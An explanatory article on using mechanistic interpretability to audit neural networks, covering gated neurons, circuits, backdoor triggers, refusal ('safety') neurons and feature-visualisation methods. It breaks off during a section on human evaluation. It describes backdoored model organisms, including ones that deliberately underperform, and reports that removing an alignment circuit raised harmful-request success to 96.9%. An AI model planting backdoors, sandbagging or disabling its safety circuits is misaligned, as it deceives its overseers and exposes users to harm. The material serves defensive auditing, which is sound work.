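# Finding security-critical neurons and circuits in neural networks by mechanistic interpretability

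## Neurons, circuits and what makes them security-critical

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. A network gets its abilities from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. Nobody decides what any one weight is for, so studying a network is roughly like studying a compiled program without its source code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the work as a cycle of decomposing the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing them.

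Some of this work serves security, because a model may contain a harmful behaviour that ordinary testing never triggers, and its protections against misuse may depend on a small part of its weights. One way to locate such parts is to start from single neurons. The investigator looks for the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, uses them and the neuron's connections to work out what it does, and then checks whether any harmful behaviour or protection depends on it.

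### The neuron

A neuron is a hidden unit of a network that computes one number, its activation, from a list of input numbers. In the simplest case it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function f:

a = f(w · x + b)

Here x stands for the inputs, w the weights, w · x the sum of their products and b a constant. A common choice of f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron therefore stays at zero until the input matches the pattern in its weights well enough, then its activation rises with the match. Without the nonlinearity, extra layers would add nothing, because a stack of weighted sums is equivalent to one weighted sum.

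Image networks usually apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. Each set of weights produces a grid of activations called a channel. If the weights match a vertical edge, the grid has high values wherever the picture has one. Because all positions in a channel share the same weights, researchers mostly treat the channel as the unit of study in image models.

Language models have a different layout. A transformer, the architecture behind most of them, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the step from one layer to the next as a plain addition:

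new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from several attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) processes each token's vector separately, and its hidden units are the model's neurons. Because layers only add to the residual stream, a contribution from layer 5 is still present at layer 20 unless a layer in between has cancelled it.

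Early transformers had simple neurons of the kind above. Most recent ones have gated neurons, and the usual type is SwiGLU, which Shazeer defined in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). According to *Prox* (2026), a paper on making these layers sparser, it remains the most widely adopted gated unit; Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral all have it. A SwiGLU neuron has three weight vectors, w_gate, w_up and w_down. With x now standing for the residual stream after rescaling to a standard size, the activation is

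a = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

and the neuron then adds a · w_down to the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth cousin of ReLU, SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z). It is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z, with a shallow dip below zero in between. The vector w_down never changes from one input to the next. Only the amount of it changes, and the sign.

Unlike a ReLU neuron, a gated neuron can have a large negative activation. If w_gate · x is 3, SiLU gives about 2.86 and the gate is open. If w_up · x is then 2, the activation is about 5.7 and the neuron adds 5.7 times w_down. If w_up · x is −2, the activation is about −5.7 and the neuron subtracts the same amount. When w_gate · x is −3, the gate is nearly shut, and the activation stays below 0.3 in size for either value of w_up · x. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from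 Their Input-Output Functionality*, conclude that one gated neuron can either add or subtract its output vector, depending on the context. They also observe that flipping the signs of both w_up and w_down does not change the neuron's behaviour, so whether a given input produces a positive or negative activation is an accident of training.

A gated neuron has two sets of maximally activating inputs, one for its highest positive activations and one for its most negative. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which promotes the token "John" both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by adding −w_down. A search restricted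 to the highest positive activations would have missed these prompts, and an automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention John. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd.

Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 442,368 neurons, with 12,288 in each of its 36 layers. The *Neuron Persona Library*, an online catalogue, records how the model answered when asked who it was while each neuron's w_down, in turn, was added to or subtracted from the residual stream. Each change was at least half the typical length of the residual stream. Adding the w_down of neuron 271 in layer 7 produced the answer "I am a smallpox virus." Even with changes this large, fewer than 4% made the model claim to be someone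 or something other than an AI.

### Features, circuits and ablation

Rai and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input that people can understand and that the network encodes in its activations. For the token "dog", a language model might encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Networks often lack the convenient arrangement of one neuron per feature. A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars in early work on an image model.

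The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a set of neurons that overlaps with other concepts' sets. This can work if each concept is rarely active, so that few interfere with each other at any one time. Cammarata disputes the hypothesis. If superposition does occur, a hidden behaviour may have no neuron of its own, and an auditor who inspects neurons one by one could miss it.

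Researchers responded with the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few learned features. In the notation of Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, it approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and each h measures how strongly that direction is present. Training pushes most of the h values to zero for any given input. The directions are also called features, although a learned direction may not correspond to a property a person would recognise.

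A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out an identifiable computation. Rai and colleagues illustrate it with the induction circuit, which continues repeated text using two attention heads, neither of which could do so alone. Suppose a passage contains the name Dursley, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later breaks off after another "D". A head in an early layer has marked "urs" as the token that followed "D". A head in a later layer uses that mark to raise the probability of "urs" as the next token.

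Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, state the idea formally. They treat the model as a graph G of components and look for a subgraph C, no larger than a fixed fraction of G, that minimises the average of

D_KL( p(y|x; G) ‖ p(y|x; C) )

over a set of inputs x for some task. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far the subgraph's output probabilities depart from those of the whole model. A good circuit is thus a small part that does nearly what the whole does, on that task.

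Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it (fixing its value at zero or at its average) and seeing what changes. Ablation is the main guard against mistaking correlation for causation, because a neuron can be active every time a behaviour occurs without contributing to it.

### Three kinds of security-critical component

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Khilar (2026) gives a simple example in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. A small language model is trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, however, the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:" and the target answer agrees with the user, right or wrong. After training, the model answers Lima when a user suggests Quito,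 but agrees with Quito if the prompt starts with the trigger phrase. The misbehaviour that the trigger switches on is called the payload.

Khilar's model is also a model organism, a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw to test detection methods. (Sharkey and colleagues use the term in an older and broader sense, for a network that many groups study, as biologists study the fruit fly.) *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for auditing methods, lists earlier model organisms that have backdoors, misbehave broadly after training on a narrow task, or deliberately underperform on capability tests. Because the experimenters know the flaw, they can score an auditor's answer.

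Some security-critical components carry a hidden behaviour that someone planted or that arose as a side effect of training. Antoun and colleagues studied a harmless planted case, a family of English-French language models in which a fixed three-word phrase makes the model continue an English prompt in French or German. They found that removing certain sparse-autoencoder features from the residual stream suppressed the language switch.

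Other components are security-critical because a safeguard depends on them. Most chat models refuse requests for dangerous help, and *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) describes the mechanism as a chain of attention heads that respond to the harmful word in a request, MLP neurons that strengthen the resulting signal, and further heads that turn the signal into a refusal. Zeroing the heads at the start of the chain reduced the contribution of the refusal heads at its end. The term "safety neurons" for such units comes from *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which restored 90% of safety performance by intervening on about 5% of all neurons, though 5% would still be some 22,000 neurons in a model the size of Qwen3-8B.

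A component can also matter for security because it recognises security-relevant content, such as malicious code or code with an exploitable flaw. Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, had Google's small model Gemma-2-2b judge 472 C and C++ functions, half of them vulnerable. They ranked neurons by how much more active they were on the vulnerable half. Switching off 20 of these neurons, in layer 7, cut detection of vulnerable code by about half. A company that uses the model to review code depends on such neurons, even though they do nothing harmful themselves.

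An auditor needs to know whether a circuit implements a backdoor or refusal, because removing it would help in the first case and do serious harm in the second. Yu and colleagues located both kinds with the same method. Removing a backdoor circuit that made up 0.42% of the model cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to 0.4%. Removing an alignment circuit made up of about 3% of the attention heads and 0.8% of the neurons raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%.

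The kinds can overlap. The heads at the start of Chu and colleagues' chain recognise harmful content, and a safeguard depends on them. A component can also recognise a backdoor's trigger without controlling the backdoor's behaviour. Antoun and colleagues found attention and MLP features that fired reliably on the trigger phrase, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Such a feature could still help an auditor find the trigger, but deleting it would usually leave the backdoor working.

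### The auditor's problem

An auditor receives a model from someone else and wants to know whether it contains hidden behavior. The auditor has the weights and can run the model on any available data. In the better case, the auditor also has a trusted earlier version for reference. Khilar's auditor has the suspect model's base model, along with a few clean fine-tunes of it for calibration, and can subtract the old weights from the new to see exactly what the extra training changed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base model. In both cases, the auditor lacks the trigger and does not know whether one exists.

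Finding a backdoor's trigger phrase by guessing is infeasible. One of Khilar's models has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and the trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, so there are roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ possible phrases of that length. Ordinary test questions don't help either, because a well-made backdoor doesn't change the model's accuracy on them.

The lack of a trigger is also a problem for the standard way of finding circuits. Yu and colleagues' definition needs a set of inputs on which the model shows the behaviour, and for a backdoor those are the inputs that contain the trigger. The auditor has to start from a neuron instead and look for inputs that drive its activation to either extreme. If the neuron helps recognise the trigger, those inputs should include the trigger or something close to it. However, the auditor's data almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the strongest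 examples in them may show only what the neuron does on ordinary inputs. This is a reason to construct inputs as well as search for them. The approach might also miss the backdoor if the network spreads its recognition of the trigger over many neurons, since perhaps none of them reaches an extreme.

With those reservations, an audit of a single unit would go through these steps:

1. Find the inputs that drive the unit to its extremes, at both ends if it is a gated neuron, by searching data or by constructing inputs through optimisation.
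2. Describe what the inputs have in common. At this stage the description is a guess, since, as Sharkey and colleagues warn, highly activating examples establish a correlation and no more.
3. Trace the circuit: which earlier components drive the unit, and which later ones respond to what it adds.
4. Test the account by intervention. If the description is right, ablating the unit or forcing it on should change the model's output in a way the auditor can predict beforehand.
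5. Decide whether the unit is dangerous.

No measurement alone settles the last step. A neuron that responds to descriptions of malware might help the model refuse to write malware, spot it in someone else's code, or produce it. The auditor has to know what the neuron's output leads to and what the owner wanted from the model. Even the payload may look like an ordinary fault. Language models commonly give in to a user who insists on a wrong answer, and in Khilar's example only the dependence of this behavior on the words "Quartz ledger:" shows that it was planted.

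## Constructing images that activate a unit most strongly

Feature visualisation is the usual way to construct images that activate a unit most strongly. It starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels in small steps to raise the unit's activation. This suits images because pixel values vary continuously. Text tokens are discrete, so language models need modified versions of the method.

### Gradient ascent on the pixels

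The goal is to find the image

x* = argmax [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where a(x) is the unit's activation on image x. R is a regulariser, a number that is large for images unlike natural ones, and λ sets how much it counts. Leaving R aside for a moment, the image changes at each step by the rule

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

The gradient ∂a/∂x gives, for each pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became brighter, and η is the step size. Backpropagation computes the gradient as in training, but the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. With a regulariser, the gradient of a − λR replaces ∂a/∂x. The same procedure can construct images that make a gated neuron's activation strongly negative by maximising −a(x).

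A neuron with only two input pixels is enough to follow the calculation by hand. Let

a(x) = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), with |x| ≤ 1

The gradient is (3, 4) wherever the sum is positive. With η = 0.1, the first step from (0.1, 0), where the activation is 0.3, leads to (0.4, 0.4), where it is 2.8. The second step leads to (0.7, 0.8), which is slightly outside the limit. Shrinking it back to length 1 gives about (0.66, 0.75), where the activation is about 4.99. Further steps converge on the best image, (0.6, 0.8), which is the weight vector (3, 4) divided by its length and has an activation of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

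Without the limit on |x|, the activation would grow forever. A penalty can also prevent this. With R(x) = x₁² + x₂² and λ = 2.5, the maximum is again at (0.6, 0.8). The starting point also matters. From (−0.1, 0), the ReLU outputs zero, so the gradient is zero and the image never changes.

In a deep network, the gradient of a unit's activation differs from image to image, and the activation has many local maxima. Gradient ascent usually finds a maximum near its starting point, and that maximum may not be the highest.

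### What to maximise

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the main choices of what to maximise. A neuron at one position in an image network receives input from only part of the picture, so maximising it changes only that part. Maximising a whole channel fills the picture with the pattern the channel responds to, often repeated many times. Olah and colleagues used channels for most of their images. Maximising the sum of squared activations in an entire layer strengthens whatever patterns the layer already responds to. The DeepDream pictures of 2015 used this objective.

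For a classifier's output there are two options. The logit z_i is the raw score for class i, and the probability is

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

A class's probability can rise because the other classes' logits fall. With two classes, logits of 5 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.993, while logits of 1 and −5 give it 0.998, although the evidence for the class is weaker. Olah and colleagues got better images by maximizing logits than by maximizing probabilities, though they were unsure whether this was the reason.

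The target can also be a direction, a weighted combination of neurons. Olah and colleagues added a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron and obtained a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions often gave interpretable pictures too, but less often than single neurons. *Probing the Probes* (2025) maximises f(x) · v / |f(x)|, which measures how closely a layer's activations f(x) point along a chosen concept vector v. *SALVE* (2025) applies the method to features from a sparse autoencoder. Using directions lets an auditor visualise a concept that has no neuron of its own, if the auditor already has a direction to try.

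Vision transformers, which use small square patches of an image as tokens, need a slightly different choice of what to maximize. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) pick one coordinate of the model's hidden state and combine its values across all tokens, by analogy with a channel. This coordinate is part of the residual stream and is not an MLP neuron, although the same procedure would work for MLP neurons.

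### Why the result is noise

Without a regulariser, gradient ascent on a deep network produces an image full of speckle and fine repeating patterns. The image activates the unit strongly, but a person can recognise little in it. The patterns are high-frequency, meaning that values change sharply from one pixel to the next, whereas values in natural images mostly change more gradually.

Part of the reason is that many small changes add up. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a unit had a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 on each value, raising the values with positive weights by 0.01 and lowering the others by 0.01 would increase the weighted sum by about 15. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is almost invisible. The same sensitivity makes adversarial examples possible. These are images altered slightly so that a classifier gives the wrong answer.

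The network's architecture also contributes to the noise. Many convolutional networks shrink the image by moving a filter two pixels at a time. If the filter is three pixels wide, it covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixel 3 lies in two windows and pixel 4 in only one, so backpropagation tends to give pixel 3 a larger gradient. In two dimensions this produces a checkerboard pattern, and each such layer adds another. Olah and colleagues consider this an important cause but do not claim to understand the noise fully. Overlapping windows cannot be the only cause, because vision transformers also produce high-frequency noise, even though they usually cut the image into patches that do not overlap.

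### Regularisers and their assumptions

Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent proposed the method in 2009 with hardly any regularisation. Much of the later work restricts which images gradient ascent can reach. Each restriction rests on an assumption about what the unit might be detecting.

The most direct remedy is to penalise high frequencies. In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced total variation as a penalty for this purpose:

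R(x) = Σ |x_(i+1,j) − x_(i,j)| + |x_(i,j+1) − x_(i,j)|

A total variation penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Other methods blur the image after each optimisation step. Both approaches make neighbouring pixels more alike, so they suppress real edges along with the noise.

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, also in 2015, shifted the image by a few random pixels before each step. After a small shift, speckle that depends on exact alignment with the network's filters no longer activates the unit, but a recognizable feature such as a dog's ear still does. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps. Both methods assume that the unit tolerates such changes. If a unit responds to a pattern only at one exact position, the pattern could come out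 blurred or not appear at all.

Another approach changes the coordinates in which the ascent takes place. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients of light to pixel-scale ripples. Instead of adjusting pixels, the procedure adjusts the waves' coefficients z and computes the image from them:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, and the weights w make the slow waves larger and the fast ones smaller. Two neighbouring pixels can illustrate the effect if they are written as x₁ = s + 0.1d and x₂ = s − 0.1d, where s is their average and d controls their difference. Suppose the gradient for the pixels is (5, −3). Ascent on the pixels directly would push them apart, but ascent in s and d moves them in proportion to (2.08, 1.92), so both become brighter. The activation still rises, and the difference can still build up if the gradient keeps pushing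 the pixels apart over many steps.

This change of coordinates leaves the peaks where they are, but it can affect which one the ascent reaches. Olah and colleagues combined it with random transformations and produced clear pictures for every channel they visualised in GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. They could not tell whether the new coordinates led the ascent to different peaks or only sped it up.

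A stronger restriction is to produce the image with a second network, as Nguyen and colleagues did in 2016 using a generator trained on realistic pictures. The ascent adjusts the generator's input, so every candidate looks plausible. This method gives the most realistic pictures, but a viewer can't be sure which details come from the unit and which from the generator. It also assumes that the generator can produce whatever the unit detects. This is a serious drawback for an auditor, since a planted trigger may not resemble anything in the generator's training data.

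### Several images for one unit

Gradient ascent from one starting point gives one picture, and a unit may respond to several kinds of thing. Olah and colleagues dealt with this by optimising a group of images together and adding a term that rewards differences between them. For each image they compute a matrix G with the entries

G_ij = Σ over positions of (channel i × channel j)

which records how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places. The diversity term is minus the sum of the cosine similarities between the images' matrices. Two images with the same mixture of textures therefore score badly, even if the textures are in different places.

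One GoogLeNet unit shows why this helps. Its single optimised picture contained eyes and downward-curving edges and looked like the top of a dog's head. The diverse set included pictures without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur. Dataset examples supported this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another unit produced cats, foxes and cars, so it was polysemantic, like the cat-and-car neuron that Cammarata recalls.

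The term can also force meaningless differences between pictures. Olah and colleagues saw unrelated details, such as eyes, appear only because they made one picture differ from the others. A group of four or six pictures also may not cover everything the unit responds to, especially a rare trigger.

### Fixing the magnitudes

The 2017 recipe fails on newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) applied it to every class of a vision transformer and averaged the frequency content of the resulting images. The images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do, even though the weights w favour low frequencies. Fel and colleagues did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG.

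Their solution, MACO, uses the fact that every Fourier coefficient has a magnitude r and a phase φ:

z = r e^(iφ)

The magnitude is the strength of a wave and the phase is its position. MACO fixes all the magnitudes at their average over natural photographs and optimises only the phases. High-frequency noise cannot build up because the energy at each frequency never changes. Fixed magnitudes also fix the overall length of the image, so they replace the constraint |x| ≤ 1 from the two-pixel example and leave no λ to tune. Fel and colleagues needed only 256 steps and two random transformations, cropping and added noise. They chose to fix the magnitudes because research shows that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

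To test MACO, Fel and colleagues generated 500 images per network, each for a different class logit, and gave them to six other classifiers. Images made from the vision transformer got the intended label 48% to 84% of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 25% to 62% for the 2017 method. The gain in realism was smaller. MACO scored 242 and the 2017 method 258 on FID, a standard measure of how far a set of images is from real ones (lower is better).

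Making the images more realistic also lowers their activation. When Fel and colleagues removed the cropping and noise from MACO on another vision transformer, the class logit rose from about 5 to 11.7, while FID worsened from 208 to 325. The image with the highest activation can therefore be very unlike the network's normal inputs. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports an extreme case from a model that predicts human brain activity. For a face-selective brain area, the predicted response to an optimised image was about four times the predicted response to a photograph of a face.

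Because MACO fixes the magnitudes, its images cannot contain more of a fine grid, for instance, than the average photograph has at that frequency, so it may do badly on a unit that detects one. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing a spurious feature, one that the network relies on although it is unrelated to the object, may require images unlike natural ones. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) still applies MACO, using it on the sum of the neurons that contributed most to a classifier's decision.

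### Matching the activations of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the generated image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of real reference images, instead of maximising the unit's activation. The references for a class are random images of that class, while those for an inner neuron are the patches of training images that score highest for it.

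The comparison works by sorting. Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 1, 9 and 2 at four positions of the generated image, and 3, 0, 1 and 4 in the reference. Matching the largest to the largest, and so on down, gives the targets 3, 0, 4 and 1. The loss is the mean squared difference,

(2² + 1² + 5² + 1²) / 4 = 7.75

and the strongest correction falls on the 9. Because positions do not matter, the generated image need not copy the layout of any reference. It does need about the same number of high activations. A picture with forty dog's eyes would have too many, so the repetition common in older visualisations goes away.

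Inner neurons pose a further difficulty because their reference images can also activate irrelevant channels. For example, many reference images for a neuron that detects animal ears contain grass, so channels that respond to grass are active too. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by an estimate of its contribution to the target neuron, which removes most of the grass.

They tested the method on images for classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The table gives the percentage of images that received the intended label, first from the network each image was made for and then from CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text.

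| Network | Own label, MACO | Own label, VITAL | CLIP, MACO | CLIP, VITAL | CLIP, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29.4 | 99.9 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 66.1 | 100.0 | 7.2 | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 9.2 | 99.9 | 9.3 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.3 | 99.8 | 3.9 | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.9 | 89.6 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 65.8 |

MACO scores low on the network's own label even though it maximises the logit of that class. Görgün and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant features in the images, which lead the network to predict another class. VITAL does well even on the two vision transformers (the bottom rows), where earlier methods performed worst. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to generate a class image, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO. For an inner neuron, VITAL takes two to three minutes.

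These scores measure how recognisable an image is, and VITAL has an advantage because it imitates real images of the class. They do not show that VITAL captures everything the network uses. This matters for an audit because, if the reference images do not contain a backdoor's trigger, matching their activations pulls the generated image towards the unit's ordinary behaviour and away from the trigger. Gradient ascent on the activation does not depend on examples, so its less recognisable images may be more useful in an audit.

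### Methods based on diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in stages, usually guided by a text prompt. In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) search for a prompt whose image strongly activates a chosen unit in a classifier. A language model fills in the blanks of a sentence, the diffusion model draws the result, and the unit's activation determines how to change the words. Gradients pass through the whole chain but update only a short list of numbers placed in front of the sentence. The gradients became so weak along the way that Carnemolla and colleagues had to add a second training signal, which rewards words that have already produced high activations.

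They tried this on 30 ImageNet classes, with 100 images per class. The search took about ten minutes per class. The optimised prompts activated the target class in 75% of images on average, compared with 65% for prompts that only named the class. Nearly all of the gain came from 15 classes selected for their spurious features, where the rate rose from 43% to 63%. For the other 15, it rose from 86% to 88%. The method is therefore most useful when the class name is a poor guide to what the classifier responds to, as it would be for a hidden behaviour. But it can only find things that a few words can describe and the diffusion model can generate. *LINE* (2026), which also explains neurons by generating images from text, may miss abstract concepts such as "weighted axis" for this reason.

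Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, do without the prompt and let the unit's activation guide the diffusion model directly. They also change the goal from one best image to a whole distribution of images,

q(x) ∝ p(x) e^(βa(x))

where p(x) is the probability of x among natural images and β sets how strongly the activation counts. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images. It is also closely related to the original objective. The single most probable image under q is the one that maximises a(x) + (1/β) log p(x), which is a(x) − λR(x) with R = −log p and λ = 1/β.

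Sampling from q can still give very different pictures from maximising. If every pixel varied independently around medium grey, the most probable image would be plain grey, but a random draw would almost never be. Zhou and colleagues also compare q with a search that keeps only dataset images above an activation threshold. Most of these images are just above the threshold, so changing it slightly can replace many of them. In a two-dimensional simulation with the average activation matched at 7, q differed from the original distribution by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the threshold method differed by 0.62. They then applied their method to sparse features of DINOv3, a recent vision model from Meta.

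Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, train a small network instead of optimising each image. The network arranges image descriptions so that those with high activations gather around one point and those with low activations around another. Moving an image's description towards either point and passing it to a diffusion model gives a picture that should raise or lower the activation. Most of their tests used predicted responses of human brain areas. In one area, their pictures lowered the predicted response by 0.70, while an earlier method, which reversed the direction that raises the response, increased it by 0.19. Reversing the direction could also fail for gated neurons, whose two extremes need not be visual opposites. The evidence from artificial networks is thin, however. It consists of example units, and even with the better pictures it remained unclear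 what the one from a vision transformer detects.

In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) visualised some internal units of the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5. They optimised the compressed version of the image that the model works on, and compared the raw channels of one layer with features from a sparse autoencoder. When they started from random noise, they got only high-frequency noise for every unit compared, so they had to start from an image generated while artificially strengthening the unit. Even then, most raw channels produced images that mixed different concepts. One channel's image showed eyes, paws, feathers and fur, and raised its activation to 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal use.

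The autoencoder's features were clearer. The images constructed for one of them showed coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right, whatever the random seed. The dataset images that activated this feature most strongly had no object or texture in common, and their shared diagonal was easy to miss without the constructed images. The starting images had no consistent diagonal, so the pattern must have come from the optimisation. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged their results by eye, and tuned the method on only the first 30 channels and 30 features of a single layer.

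## How well activating images predict what a unit does

Images that strongly activate a unit are useful to an auditor if they help the auditor predict how the unit will respond to other images. Researchers have tested this on people since 2020. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, defines the utility of an explanation as

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

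The subtraction matters because people can often guess correctly without understanding the unit, and some published scores look weaker after it.

### The first tests, 2020 to 2024

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such test on the inner units of an image network. Participants saw reference images that activate one channel of GoogLeNet most strongly, next to images that activate it least. They then looked at two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's range, and picked the one they expected to activate it more, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

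In the main experiment by Borowski and colleagues, ten people were right 82% of the time with synthetic images made by the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues. With ordinary ImageNet photographs, included only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any reference images they were close to chance, so synthetic images raised accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points and photographs by roughly 40. A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking. When participants saw only one reference image, they were right 65% of the time with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. People with experience of neural networks did no better than beginners.

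However, a channel's top photographs may not show whether it responds to dogs' eyes or to whole faces, because dogs' eyes usually appear in dogs' faces. Supporters of synthetic images argued that optimisation isolates the feature that causes the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by asking people to predict how hiding part of a photograph would affect a channel's activation. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates the channel and covered a different part of each with a square patch. In one copy the patch reduced the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more.

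The experiment had 323 online participants and more than 12,000 trials. People were right 60% of the time without reference images and 67% of the time with nine varied synthetic images. Accuracy was 66% to 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Simple rules that use no reference images, such as choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible, reached 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and beat the online participants by only 1 to 6 points. Synthetic images therefore raised accuracy by about 7 points on this task, and there was no sign that they isolate causes better than photographs do.

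Both experiments used GoogLeNet, and there were reasons to expect larger models to be easier to interpret. A model with more units might not need to use one unit for several purposes, and models trained on more data make decisions more like people's. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first task on nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 responses passed all the quality checks.

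Every model scored about 80% with photographs. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images in every model where the researchers compared the two, including a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. However, that model's synthetic images were more helpful than those of an ordinary ResNet-50.

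The same study included a harder version of the task, which matters more for an audit. In the standard version, the two photographs in each question came from the very ends of the unit's activation range. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme photographs, at the 99th percentile, and kept the same reference images. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and came close to chance when they were synthetic images. The activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top to suggest that the new photographs activated the unit for a different reason. Participants had apparently learned to recognise the images that activate the unit most without learning much about its other responses.

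Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would have cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look to people. The program compares each of the two new photographs with both sets of references and estimates the probability of a correct choice. Its scores for single units had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data would allow. The paper also used the program to select units predicted to be very easy or very hard, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

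The program scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, and more accurate models tended to have less readable units. An auditor could use it to find units whose top photographs have little in common. A high score is less informative, since it only means that the images at each end of the range look alike.

### Guessing by elimination

The original task's scores are inflated. If a unit's top photographs all show fish and its bottom ones show monkeys, a participant who sees a monkey in one of the two new photographs can reject it without knowing whether the unit detects scales, fins or water.

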